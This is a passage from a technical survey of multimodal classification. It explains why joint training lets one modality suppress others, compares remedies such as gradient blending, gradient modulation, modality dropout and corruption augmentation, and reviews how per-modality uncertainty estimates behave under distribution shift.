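Adding modalities can make a video classifier less accurate. In *What Makes Training Multi-modal Classification Networks Hard?*, Wang, Tran and Feiszli (2020) trained networks on Kinetics, a collection of clips showing 400 human actions. Colour frames alone gave 72.6% accuracy. Adding sound lowered this to 71.4%, adding optical flow to 71.3%, and adding both to 70.0%. A joint network could match the colour network by ignoring its other inputs, but training did not produce such a network.

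Wang and colleagues attributed the drop to overfitting. The network that used sound and colour had nearly twice as many parameters as the colour-only network, and its training error was lower but its validation error was higher. Sound also overfitted faster than colour, so no single training schedule suited both. With ordinary dropout, which switches off individual units, the joint network scored only 0.3 points above the colour-only network.

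Peng, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Balanced Multimodal Learning via On-the-fly Gradient Modulation*, gave a different explanation, based on the gradients. Suppose a model concatenates audio and video features and applies one linear layer, so that its scores are $f = W^a\phi^a + W^v\phi^v + b$. For one training example, the gradient that updates the video encoder's parameters $\theta^v$ is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \theta^v} = \left(\frac{\partial (W^v\phi^v)}{\partial \theta^v}\right)^{\!\top} (p - e_y),$$

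where $p$ is the vector of predicted probabilities and $e_y$ has a 1 at the correct label and 0 elsewhere. The first factor involves only video. The second, the error signal, is the same for both encoders.

Suppose there are two classes and neither encoder has learned anything. The model gives the correct label a probability of 0.5, so the error signal has size 0.5. If audio is easier to learn, it may soon raise the correct label's logit to 4 above the other's. The probability is then 0.982 and the error signal is 0.018, about 28 times smaller, even though the video encoder still hasn't learned anything.

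Examples that a network gets wrong from audio alone still produce a large error signal, but a big network may fit the audio so well that few such examples remain in the training set. *Improving Multi-Modal Learning with Uni-Modal Teachers* (2021) notes that the stronger modality can reach nearly 100% training accuracy while the weaker one remains under-trained. In its experiments, jointly trained video encoders evaluated alone could not exceed 40% accuracy, even on the training data. If the audio then degrades, such a model can do little to compensate using video.

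### Theory of modality competition

In *Modality Competition*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022) proved that joint training can leave a modality unlearned even though it would be learned well alone. They assume data with two modalities and $K$ classes. Each class has its own feature direction in each modality, and each input mixes the correct class's feature with noise and usually weaker traces of other classes. With a small probability $\mu_r$, modality $r$ is "insufficient", meaning that the correct class's feature is weaker than the traces of other classes. The network encodes each modality with one layer, sums the resulting features and feeds the sum to a fixed output layer. The theorems hold for large $K$ and small gradient steps.

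Trained alone, each modality reaches zero training error and a test error of about $\mu_r$. Joint training also reaches zero training error, but with high probability at least one encoder learns poor features. If $p_r$ is the probability that modality $r$ prevails, the joint network's test error is about

$$p_1\mu_1 + p_2\mu_2.$$

With $\mu_1 = 0.01$, $\mu_2 = 0.05$ and $p_1 = 0.8$, this is 0.018, which is worse than the 0.01 of the better modality alone. An ideal fused model would fail only when both modalities are insufficient, which has probability 0.0005 if the two insufficiencies are independent.

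The competition between modalities starts with the random initial weights. Let $\Gamma$ measure how well an encoder's best-aligned neuron matches a class feature. Early in training, $\Gamma$ grows at a rate roughly proportional to $\Gamma^{q-1}$ with $q \ge 3$, which magnifies small leads. For $q = 3$ and equal growth constants, an encoder that starts at 0.011 reaches 1 when one starting at 0.010 has only reached about 0.1. By then the loss is falling, and the slower encoder stays near its starting point. Even a modality with a much weaker signal has some chance of being learned first, and which modality is learned first can differ between classes. Two training runs on the same data may therefore produce models vulnerable to different sensor failures.

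Besides assuming a shallow network, the proof guarantees only that the losing encoder's test error is at least $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of classes. The paper likens this to random guessing, but random guessing has an error of $1 - 1/K$, so the guarantee is much weaker than the comparison suggests. The experiments support a stronger effect than the proof guarantees. When Huang and colleagues classified items using pictures and text, the jointly trained image encoder had zero accuracy on some classes that an image-only network could recognise.

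Joint training can also suppress a modality that is no weaker than the other. *Understanding and Overcoming Cross-modal Fusion Bias in Multimodal Anomaly Detection* (2026) tracked learning through the Fisher information, which measures how strongly a model's predictions respond to changes in its parameters. Colour and depth followed similar curves when trained separately, but in all three joint models one suppressed the other. Helping the model learn from the suppressed modality early in training, while preserving what it had learned from the dominant one, prevented the bias.

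The depth of fusion affects how long a network uses only one modality. Take independent inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ with variances $s_1^2 = 4$ and $s_2^2 = 1$, and a target $y = x_1 + x_2$. A linear network that fuses after two layers computes $v_1u_1x_1 + v_2u_2x_2$. If all weights start at 0.01 and training takes very small steps on half the squared error, the products $p_m = v_mu_m$ follow

$$\frac{dp_m}{dt} = 2s_m^2\,p_m(1 - p_m).$$

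The first modality gets halfway to its final weight at $t = 1.15$ and the second at $t = 4.61$. Between those times, the network is nearly unimodal. A network that fuses after one layer computes $v(u_1x_1 + u_2x_2)$. Learning $x_1$ raises the shared weight $v$, which speeds up the learning of $u_2$ and shrinks the delay between the two modalities from about 3.5 to about 0.5. In linear networks generally, fusing at a deeper layer lengthens the unimodal phase. An overparameterized network may fit the training set during that phase and never learn the second modality properly.

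Correlation between the modalities lengthens the delay. Once the network has learned $x_1$, the signal for learning $x_2$ shrinks to $1 - \rho^2$ of its original size, where $\rho$ is their correlation, or 19% at $\rho = 0.9$. So the redundancy that lets one modality back up another also slows the learning of the backup. Late fusion avoids this problem only if the branches train separately rather than on a shared loss.

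### How to detect a neglected modality

Three tests can reveal the problem, and each can mislead on its own.

| Test | What it measures | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Train a model on each modality alone | How much each modality can contribute | A fused model can beat every unimodal baseline and still contain weak encoders |
| Remove each modality at test time | How much the fused model depends on it | A blank input is itself unfamiliar and may do extra damage |
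| Freeze each encoder and train a simple classifier on its features | How much the encoder has learned | The fused model's final layer may not use what the encoder learned |

*BalanceBenchmark* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) compared training methods on seven datasets. Plain joint training was less accurate than the best single modality on only one, CMU-MOSEI (78.99% against 80.58% for text). On CREMA-D, a set of short clips in which actors express emotions, the joint model's 65.50% beat both audio (59.38%) and video (58.10%). But both modalities performed worse inside the joint model than when trained alone, which can't be seen from these accuracies. Video dropped more than audio. Peng and colleagues found the same on VGGSound by training classifiers on frozen encoders.

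Xu and colleagues also measure imbalance with Shapley values, which average the accuracy a modality adds over every order in which the modalities could join the model. For two modalities, the difference between their Shapley values simplifies to

$$\mathcal{I} = |v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\})|,$$

where $v(\{m\})$ is the model's accuracy when it receives only modality $m$. A model that fails equally without either input therefore looks balanced. LINet's accuracy with colour alone and with depth alone differed by only 0.6 points. After modality dropout the difference rose to 2 points, even though the network had become much more robust. It is safer to report the accuracy for each modality than to rely on the difference.

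### A separate loss for each modality

The most direct remedy gives every encoder its own small classifier $g_m$ and adds its loss to the joint one:

$$L = w_0\,\ell(f(x), y) + \sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m\,\ell\big(g_m(\phi_m(x^{(m)})), y\big).$$

In the two-class example, the video encoder now receives an error signal of 0.5 from its own loss, however well audio is doing. The weights matter because a modality with little information may start to memorise the training labels. Wang and colleagues' method, Gradient-Blending, sets

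$$w_m \propto \frac{G_m}{O_m^2},$$

where $G_m$ is the improvement in validation loss over a stretch of training and $O_m$ is the growth in the gap between training and validation loss. A modality with $G = 0.4$ and $O = 0.2$ gets eight times the weight of one with $G = 0.2$ and $O = 0.4$. The joint loss gets its weight in the same way. On Kinetics, the network with colour and sound reached 74.7% with fixed weights and 75.8% with weights recomputed during training, compared with 72.6% for colour alone. Estimating the weights requires extra training runs for each modality and for the joint model.

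A separate loss can also conflict with the joint one. MMPareto adjusts the update so that its direction suits all the losses. In Xu and colleagues' comparison, it raised accuracy from 65.50% to 79.97% on CREMA-D, but only from 48.08% to 49.35% on VGGSound. *Improving Multi-Modal Learning with Uni-Modal Teachers* instead trains a network on each modality alone, then uses those networks to provide targets for the joint model's encoders.

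Separate losses prepare a model for when its dominant modality is missing, since the other encoders and their classifiers can still make predictions. But they do not train the joint classifier to give less weight to bad data. In the two-sensor example from the previous section, both sensors were fully learned, and heavy noise in one still ruined the result. They also do not help when only the combination of inputs is informative, as in the exclusive-or problem, because they then give the encoders nothing useful to learn.

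### Slowing down the dominant modality

Gradient modulation leaves the loss unchanged and reduces the updates to the encoder that is ahead. At each step, Peng and colleagues' method estimates the probability $s_i^u$ that modality $u$ alone would give to the correct label of example $i$. For audio, it then computes

$$\rho^a = \frac{\sum_i s_i^a}{\sum_i s_i^v}, \qquad k^a = \begin{cases} 1 - \tanh(\alpha\rho^a) & \text{if } \rho^a > 1,\\ 1 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

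and multiplies the audio encoder's gradient by $k^a$. Video gets the same treatment with the ratio inverted. If audio averages 0.8 and video 0.4, then $\rho^a = 2$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, $k^a$ is 0.24, so the audio encoder learns at about a quarter of its normal speed. The video encoder's updates are not enlarged directly. They stay useful for longer because audio takes longer to shrink the shared error.

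The method also adds random noise to the gradients, on the grounds that modulation makes updates less noisy and noisy updates tend to generalise better. On CREMA-D, accuracy rose from 51.7% for concatenation to 59.0% with modulation and 61.9% with modulation and noise. But noise alone reached 60.2%, so better balance cannot explain the whole gain. In Xu and colleagues' setup, the modulation method improved results on CREMA-D by only 2.3 points. *AIM* (2025), a later modulation method, reports a gain of 13.85 points over joint training on the same dataset.

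Modulation needs no extra classifiers, but Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the encoders in their model still did not outperform the best unimodal model. Modulation also does not train the model on damaged inputs, so it can help under distribution shift only indirectly, by strengthening the second encoder.

Forcing the modalities to be equal can reduce clean accuracy. Xu and colleagues varied the settings of a modulation method and of Gradient-Blending on CREMA-D. Accuracy rose as imbalance fell, then levelled off. At the most balanced setting, it was below its peak and could fall below that of plain joint training. One modality may carry more information than the others, and a model that treats them all equally wastes some of that information.

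### Modality dropout and its side effects

Modality dropout draws a set $S$ of modalities to keep for each training example, blanks the rest, and minimises the average loss

$$L = \sum_S \pi(S)\,\ell\big(f(x^S), y\big),$$

where $\pi(S)$ is the probability of drawing $S$. If each of two modalities drops out independently 20% of the time, the model sees both in 64% of examples, each one alone in 16% and neither in 4%. When audio is blank, video has to reduce the loss by itself. Because the loss is an average, a rare combination has little influence; group DRO, a worst-case method, gives more weight to the combination with the highest loss.

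The table shows the drawback in the two-sensor example, again with fixed weights. It lists the best weights for four kinds of training and the resulting squared errors. The noise variance is 0.5 for a normal sensor and 8 for a noisy one.

| Training data | Weights on A, B | Both normal | B absent | B noisy | A noisy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 0.40, 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
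| Each sensor blank in 20% of examples | 0.43, 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.41 | 1.62 | 1.62 |
| B noisy in half of the examples | 0.62, 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 3.16 |
| A noisy in a quarter, B in another quarter | 0.23, 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Dropout slightly improves the prediction when B is absent, with almost no loss of accuracy on normal data. But it does this by raising the weight on each sensor, which makes heavy noise more harmful. A nonlinear network may avoid this by learning to detect a blank input and adjusting only then.

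Dropping only one modality during training biases a model towards the other. *A Study of Dropout-Induced Modality Bias on Robustness to Missing Video Frames* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measured this bias in Mandarin speech recognition, using recordings of people talking over one another in rooms with a television. Sound carries most of the information, and lip movements help when the sound is unclear. The figures below are character error rates, so lower is better.

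| Training | Complete video | Half the frames missing | No video |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Audio only | 25.13% | 25.13% | 25.13% |
| Audio and complete video | 21.14% | 25.57% | 26.65% |
| Missing frames in every example | 23.26% | 24.27% | 25.91% |
| Missing frames in half of the examples | 21.72% | 23.37% | 25.64% |
| The same, with distillation | 21.11% | 22.78% | 25.45% |
| The same, with distillation and an audio adapter | 21.11% | 22.78% | 24.94% |

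Without dropout, the audio-visual model was worse than the audio-only model once half the video frames were missing. Applying dropout to every training example made it more robust, but 2.12 points worse on complete video. As the dropout rate rose, the model's transcripts and internal features became more like those of the audio-only model, so it was more robust partly because it used video less.

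Keeping half of the examples complete removed most of the cost. Dai and colleagues removed the rest through distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher. The teacher sees the complete video and the student sees the same clip with frames missing. The student minimises

$$L = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(S_{\text{teacher}}, S_{\text{student}}) + (1 - \beta)\,L_{\text{speech}},$$

where $\beta = 0.1$, KL measures the difference between the two networks' normalised internal features, and $L_{\text{speech}}$ is the ordinary recognition loss. This discourages the student from drifting towards an audio-only solution. Compared with a network that started from the same weights and trained without distillation, the error fell from 21.53% to 21.11% on complete video and from 23.65% to 22.78% with half the frames missing. When there is no video at all, the final version switches on an adapter,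 a small set of extra weights in the audio branch, and bypasses the video branch. Only then did it beat the audio-only model on sound alone.

Modality dropout does not always reduce performance on clean data. LINet improved on clean data with dropout. In Peng and colleagues' tests on CREMA-D, dropping audio raised accuracy from 51.7% to 54.4%, and dropping video raised it to 53.3%. Dai and colleagues argue that dropping the dominant modality can correct an existing bias, while dropping the secondary one deepens it. This fits the larger gain from dropping audio, the stronger modality in CREMA-D, although dropping video also helped a little.

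Missing data can act like uneven dropout when a dataset lacks some modalities more often than others. If audio is missing from 80% of the training examples and text from 20%, the text encoder learns from four times as many examples. *BALM* (2026) finds that unequal missing rates unbalance both the learned features and the optimisation. Its correction can be added to existing models and improved robustness in several types of them. The overall missing rate, 50% in this example, can hide the imbalance, so developers should check the rate for each modality.

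### Training on corrupted inputs

Corruption augmentation replaces some training inputs with damaged versions and keeps their labels. If $c$ is a corruption drawn from a chosen set $C$, training minimises

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\big[\ell(f(c(x)), y)\big].$$

Training on damaged inputs addresses noise, blur and similar damage more directly than the other remedies, because the final layer learns how far to rely on features from such inputs. The choice of $C$ determines which kinds of damage the model is prepared for. In the two-sensor table, adding noise to B in half of the training examples cuts the error under that noise from 1.40 to 0.33. It also shifts nearly all the weight to A, so noise in A then produces an error of 3.16, more than twice that of the model trained without added noise. Barnum and colleagues' networks similarly relied on whichever modality had been clearer in training.

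Spreading the noise over both sensors protects against damage to either, but raises the error on normal data from 0.20 to 0.35. Much of this increase occurs because the example uses one set of weights for all conditions. A model that can tell clean inputs from noisy ones can use different weights for each, as Alam's underwater network did when it gave sonar more weight for murky pictures. A neglected modality can still get too little weight, because its weak encoder may look unreliable even when its input is clean.

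Corruption augmentation cannot make up for what the encoders of the non-dominant modalities never learned. If audio is dominant and only a few training examples have noisy audio, the video encoder still gets most of its training on examples where audio dominates, so it makes sense to combine augmentation with separate losses. The training mix should keep clean examples, and every modality, including the dominant one, should be corrupted in some of the others.

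### Do the remedies help under shift?

Xu and colleagues' comparison of 17 balancing methods is the broadest of these studies. Almost every method beat plain joint training, but the tests used only clean data, so they don't show whether the gains survive a shift.

*MER-DG* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It adds an entropy-based term for each modality to the training objective, which strengthened the individual encoders. On EPIC-Kitchens, with video and sound, the resulting model lost less accuracy than the baseline when one encoder's features were noisy or set to zero, and its advantage grew with the severity of the corruption. The test added noise to the features rather than the raw input, so it does not show how the encoders would handle a blurred picture or a noisy recording. Dong and colleagues corrupted the raw input, and the methods most robust to defocus blur all included some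 form of modality balancing. Those methods also differ in other ways, so balancing may not fully explain their robustness.

*RobustA* (2025), a study of detecting unusual events from video and sound, illustrates how tests on clean data can hide differences between methods. Its method scored 80.00% and the baseline 78.30% when both modalities were intact, but the gap was much larger when one modality was missing or every test video was corrupted. *MissBench* (2026) applies similar tests to emotion and sentiment recognition. It compares cases where modalities are missing at equal and unequal rates, and adds measures for each modality to the usual accuracy scores.

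Results for missing modalities are mixed. *Plug, Play, and Fortify* (2026) reports that its robustness module achieved the best result in most cases when compared with five balancing methods, including Peng and colleagues'. In *Fusion or Confusion?* (2025), three specialised methods did not reliably outperform SimBaMM, a deliberately simple baseline, on a medical dataset with varying missing rates. One possible reason is that some specialised methods assume unrealistic training conditions. The public code for one of them starts from a model trained on complete data, which a hospital whose records have always had gaps would not have. A new method should therefore have to beat a simple model trained on the same incomplete records.

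## Estimating the uncertainty of each modality

Good training gives a model several encoders to rely on, but the model also needs a signal for when to rely less on one of them. In the two-sensor example, almost all the weight should shift to sensor A when sensor B is very noisy, which fixed weights do not allow. The signal can be a modality-specific uncertainty $u_m(x^{(m)})$, a number computed for each input that estimates how unreliable the information from modality $m$ is.

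Let $\ell_m$ be the loss of the prediction that modality $m$ makes alone. A useful uncertainty estimate $u_m$ is high when $\ell_m$ is likely to be high, and this should hold even for kinds of shift absent from training. An estimate that only tracks noise is not enough, since some noise leaves the prediction correct. The uncertainty of the fused prediction cannot replace $u_m$, because it does not show which sensor has failed. Estimators that work from class predictions therefore need a separate classifier for each modality.

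### Scores from a single prediction

A classifier gives each of $K$ classes a raw score $f_k$, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the scores to probabilities $p_k = e^{f_k}/\sum_j e^{f_j}$. Three common measures need nothing more:

$$u_{\text{conf}} = 1 - \max_k p_k, \qquad H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k, \qquad E = -\log \sum_k e^{f_k}.$$

The first measure uses only the highest class probability. The entropy $H$ also depends on how the remaining probability is spread across the other classes, so it is 0.67 for probabilities of (0.6, 0.4, 0) and 0.95 for (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). The energy $E$ uses the raw scores directly. For all three measures, a higher value means more uncertainty, and the compute needed is negligible compared with running the encoder.

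Suppose the scene classifier chooses between kitchen, office and classroom, and its colour branch gives two pictures scores that differ by exactly 5.

| | Scores | Probabilities | Entropy | Energy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Picture 1 | 8, 6, 5 | 0.844, 0.114, 0.042 | 0.52 | −8.17 |
| Picture 2 | 3, 1, 0 | 0.844, 0.114, 0.042 | 0.52 | −3.17 |

Adding 5 to every score multiplies each $e^{f_k}$ by the same factor, which cancels in the softmax. Confidence and entropy therefore depend only on the differences between the scores, while energy also depends on their overall level. If an unfamiliar picture activates few of the features the network learned, all its scores may be low, and only energy can reflect this.

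In an example from *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020), a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, had a confidence of 1.0 on a CIFAR-10 picture and 0.99 on a photographed house number, which belongs to none of its classes. The energies were −11.19 and −7.11. When thresholds were set to accept 95% of familiar pictures, the confidence threshold also accepted 51.04% of unfamiliar ones, averaged over six datasets, and the energy threshold accepted 33.01%. Energy had a smaller advantage on a standard ranking score that covers all thresholds, where it was only about one point better on average and was worse on two of the six datasets.

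These tests use pictures from other datasets, whereas a blurred picture of a kitchen still has a correct label, which the model may or may not predict. Energy also depends on the overall level of the scores, which the usual training loss does not directly fix because it depends only on the probabilities. That level can differ between encoders even on clean data, so energies from sound and video need rescaling before they can be meaningfully compared.

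### Repeated predictions

Leaving ordinary dropout on after training makes each pass through the network use different units and give a slightly different prediction $p_t$. An ensemble instead trains several copies of the network from different random starting weights, typically five, according to Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. Either way, the average $\bar p$ of $T$ predictions has an entropy that splits into two parts,

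$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p_t) + D,$$

where $D$ measures how much the predictions disagree. The first term serves as an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty and $D$ as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. If two passes give "kitchen" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the average is 0.5 and the total entropy is 0.69, of which 0.37 is disagreement. If both passes give 0.5, the total is again 0.69 but the disagreement is zero.

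The drawback of dropout sampling and ensembles is the extra computation they require. The network in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) took 150 milliseconds per image. If such a network uses dropout throughout, running 50 passes often takes 50 times as long, or about 7.5 seconds per image. Networks with dropout only in their last layers can reuse the earlier computation. An ensemble of five networks takes five times as much computation to train and run, and five times as much storage. Estimating uncertainty separately for each modality this way requires five copies of every branch.

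### Encoders that output a variance

A cheaper option adds an output for the noise itself. For a numerical target, the network predicts a mean $\mu(x)$ and a variance $\sigma^2(x)$ and minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\frac{(y_i-\mu(x_i))^2}{2\sigma^2(x_i)} + \frac{1}{2}\log\sigma^2(x_i)\right].$$

A larger variance shrinks the first term and raises the second. For a given squared error, the best value of $\sigma^2$ equals that error, so the network learns without uncertainty labels to predict large variances for the kinds of input on which it makes large errors. But a network that has nearly memorised its training data makes small errors there, which pushes the learned variance too low. *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by training the network first and then fitting the variance on held-out data, using features from the network's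 intermediate layers.

Gao, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Embracing Unimodal Aleatoric Uncertainty for Robust Multimodal Fusion*, apply the idea to features instead of final predictions. Two small layers after each encoder output a vector of means $\mu_m$ and a vector of variances, which together describe a cloud of possible features. Training draws two random points from each example's cloud and makes them more similar to each other than to points from other examples. It also pulls the clouds of the different modalities together. Averaging the spread over all features gives a single number $\sigma_m$, and the fused feature vector is

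$$\hat{x} = \sum_m \alpha_m \mu_m, \qquad \alpha_m = \frac{e^{1/\sigma_m}}{\sum_j e^{1/\sigma_j}}.$$

Spreads of 0.5 and 1 would give weights of 0.73 and 0.27. A final step compresses $\hat{x}$ to remove redundant information before classification.

Under the heaviest Gaussian noise, this method reached 62.04% on the MVSA posts and 58.85% on NYU Depth V2, about seven points above plain late fusion on each. Most of the gain on MVSA came from better features. The feature training alone (SUFA, one of the latent methods in Gong and colleagues' comparison) raised plain concatenation from 49.21% to 59.11%, while the variance-based weights and compression together added only about three points. The training objective also works against the weights, because the term that pulls the clouds together is smallest when their variances are equal. It therefore penalizes giving a noisy picture a larger variance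 than its clean caption. Gao and colleagues measured accuracy under noise but did not compare $\sigma_m$ with the errors of modality $m$.

*URMF* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses similar variances to detect sarcasm in posts with pictures, and adds a third variance for features that combine text and image. When noise replaced some of the images, the model's accuracy was 93.69% with the text and image variances and 94.77% with all three. A text-only model, which damaged images cannot affect, scored 93.97% on the same dataset. As in the earlier work, these figures therefore don't show how well the image variance tracks bad images.

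### Distance from the training data

Distance methods assume that a prediction is less reliable when the input's features lie far from those of the training data. Valdenegro-Toro describes two that need only one forward pass. DUQ learns a centre for each class and measures the distance from an input's features to the nearest centre. DDU keeps the ordinary classifier, fits a Gaussian distribution to each class's training features and treats low density as high epistemic uncertainty. Both constrain the network during training, because otherwise it may give unfamiliar inputs features similar to those of the training data.

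HyperDUM brings this approach to multimodal driving. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperdimensional Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Uncertainty Fusion in Autonomous Vehicles Perception*, start from a trained model with frozen encoders. For each modality, they multiply the features $z_m$ by a matrix that produces a much longer vector $\phi_m(z_m)$, with up to about 10,000 entries. They then add up the vectors of all training examples that share a context label $l$, such as "night" or "rain", to get a prototype:

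$$P_m^l = \sum_{i:\,l_i = l} \phi_m(z_m^i).$$

High-dimensional vectors that encode unrelated content are nearly at right angles, so the sum stays similar to the vectors in it and dissimilar to most others. For a new input, HyperDUM computes the cosine similarity between $\phi_m(z_m)$ and each prototype. It does this separately for each feature channel and each image patch, since damage may affect only some of them. A trained layer converts the similarities into weights between 0 and 1, which scale the features before fusion. Chen and colleagues fine-tune this layer and the layers after fusion.

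They tested object detection on aiMotive, a set of driving scenes recorded with camera, radar and laser ranging (lidar). They also blurred, overexposed and underexposed the pictures and simulated fog in the lidar data, none of which training had included. The scores below are average precision (higher is better). LDU is an earlier distance-based method that learns its prototypes.

| Method on aiMotive | Original test set | With added damage | Drop |
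| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No uncertainty weighting | 65.67 | 63.79 | 1.88 |
| Dropout, 10 passes | 64.56 | 63.50 | 1.06 |
| LDU | 64.69 | 63.87 | 0.82 |
| HyperDUM | 66.70 | 65.16 | 1.54 |

HyperDUM scored highest in both columns, but it already had most of its lead on the original data. Chen and colleagues emphasise that its score under damage was only 0.51 below the unweighted model's score on the original data. However, the damage lowered HyperDUM's own score by 1.54, more than it lowered the scores of LDU or dropout. For objects more than 75 metres away in rain, HyperDUM scored 40.54, below the unweighted model's 42.65, probably because the weights suppressed features that were already faint.

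On DeLiVER, a driving dataset with camera, lidar, depth and event-camera data, the task was to label every pixel. HyperDUM raised the overlap between predicted and true regions from 66.30% to 67.59%, and lowered expected calibration error from 0.0153 to 0.0120. Applying the weights after fusion gave an overlap of 66.98%, which supports estimating uncertainty before the modalities are fused. HyperDUM's estimation step also took less computation on aiMotive, at about 112 million operations compared with 264 million for LDU and 991 million for dropout.

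The method needs training data labeled by context, and those labels affect what its similarities mean. A rainy picture can closely match the "rain" prototype, so the picture's weight depends on what the trained layer learned about cameras in rain. A new kind of damage may give the layer a combination of similarities that was absent from its training data. The main experiments measure the quality of the fused output, so they do not show that each modality's similarities track that modality's own errors.

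### Why estimates fail under shift

A network can be more confident far from its training data than close to it. Many networks use ReLU units, which are linear apart from the cut-off at zero, so their scores are linear within each of a finite number of regions. As an input $x$ is scaled up to $\alpha x$, it eventually enters a region that extends to infinity, where class $k$ has the score $\alpha\, v_k^\top x + a_k$. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that the probability of one class approaches 1 as $\alpha$ grows, for almost every direction and under a mild condition on the weights.

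If two classes have scores of $0.5\alpha$ and $0.3\alpha$, the first has a probability of 0.88 at $\alpha = 10$ and 0.99995 at $\alpha = 50$. Entropy falls almost to zero. Energy also fails in this case, dropping from −5.1 to −25.0 as if the input had become more familiar. Dividing all scores by a constant only means that the same effect occurs at a larger $\alpha$. The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have limits, though Hein and colleagues also found confident predictions on noise images within those limits. They prove that classifiers based on distance to stored points give all classes nearly equal probabilities far from those points. In a distance method such as DUQ, however, the distance is between learned features, which may not change much when the input does.

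A learned variance has a different weakness. Its loss is computed only on training inputs, so nothing determines its value on other inputs. Kendall and Gal trained a network to estimate depth from pictures in the Make3D dataset, then tested it on NYU Depth V2. The average learned variance was 0.485 on Make3D and 0.461 on NYU Depth V2, while the variance between dropout passes rose from 2.78 to 4.87. The noise estimate does sometimes respond to unfamiliar data, however. When they tested a classifier trained on street scenes on indoor scenes, its aleatoric entropy rose from 0.111 to 0.264.

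Repeated predictions can fail too, since networks trained on the same data may agree on the same wrong answer. Distance methods can fail when features hardly change as the input is corrupted. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied classifiers of satellite and aerial images under simulated cloud, motion blur and sensor noise. Encoders whose features changed less under corruption tended to lose more calibration. The correlation was positive in all 15 combinations of corruption and severity but statistically significant in only six, and one encoder with very stable features was the least overconfident.

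### How to check an estimate

The most direct check is the rank correlation between $u_m$ and $\ell_m$ over a set of test inputs, which Zhang and colleagues report for their dynamic weighting method, QMF. It is best to compute this correlation separately at each severity of corruption. If clean and badly damaged inputs are pooled, the correlation may be high merely because both quantities rise with severity, even if $u_m$ does not distinguish the errors among equally damaged inputs.

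Another check is whether discarding the most uncertain inputs raises accuracy on the rest. If predictions from one modality are correct for 70 of 100 inputs and the 10 most uncertain are all errors, discarding those 10 raises accuracy to 70 out of 90, or 77.8%. Discarding 10 at random would leave it at about 70%. Lehmann and colleagues found that the benefit of discarding the least confident 10% shrank to zero as corruption got worse, and that for some encoders discarding them lowered accuracy. Under the heaviest cloud, the models' average accuracy was 15%, yet their confidence stayed so high that a threshold on it would have rejected almost nothing.

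Calibration should also be measured at every severity. It can be measured directly on probabilities, but a variance, an energy or a distance must first be converted into a probability of error, using a mapping fitted on held-out data. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) compares dropout and ensembles on CIFAR-10 and a heavily corrupted version of it, and shows that uncertainty can rise while calibration gets worse. With dropout, entropy rose from 0.120 to 0.449 on the corrupted images, but accuracy fell from 93.6% to 57.8% and calibration error grew from 0.021 to 0.251. A deep ensemble was about as accurate on the corrupted images and had a higher entropy of 0.593, but its calibration error was still 0.206.

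Lehmann and colleagues found that common fixes did not solve the problem. Temperature scaling, which divides all scores by a constant chosen on clean data, left the calibration error of encoders trained on satellite or aerial images almost unchanged under moderate cloud, at 0.403 compared with 0.400 without scaling. Ensembles helped somewhat under moderate cloud but worsened one encoder's calibration under the heaviest cloud. A Gaussian-process classifier, which is designed to be less certain away from its training data, roughly halved the error under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images.

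Uncertainty estimates for numerical predictions can also become less reliable under distribution shift. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) measures coverage, which is how often the true value falls inside a model's predicted interval. On data like the training set, the intervals from dropout and ensembles contained about 96% of true values. Under the hardest shift, no method that made a prediction for every input kept its intended coverage, including conformal methods, which use errors on held-out data to set interval widths.

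For any of these checks, some types of corruption should be held out of both training and tuning. This matters most for estimators trained on artificial corruption, such as the one in *Unbiased Dynamic Multimodal Fusion*, which predicts how much noise its developers added. A shift can also be created by how the data are split. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) moves the highest or lowest values of selected measurements from the training set to the test set. A developer could do the same with the darkest pictures or the loudest recordings.

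Palo, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Probabilistic Fusion for Multimodal Learning with Incomplete Evidence*, ran such a test on each modality separately. Their model detects an enlarged heart from a chest X-ray, an electrocardiogram (ECG) and laboratory values. Each encoder outputs a variance, and another layer outputs a reliability weight between 0 and 1. The weight divided by the variance, called the effective precision, determines the modality's influence. Training included no corrupted inputs. Palo and colleagues then corrupted one input at a time and recorded that modality's average variance and the AUROC of the fused prediction. AUROC is the chance that the model ranks a patient with the condition above one without it. On clean data it was 0.758.

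| Damaged input | Variance, clean | Mild | Moderate | Severe | AUROC, severe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X-ray | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.757 |
| ECG | 5.32 | 5.30 | 4.63 | 3.34 | 0.745 |
| Laboratory values | 2.98 | 3.10 | 3.96 | 5.85 | 0.769 |

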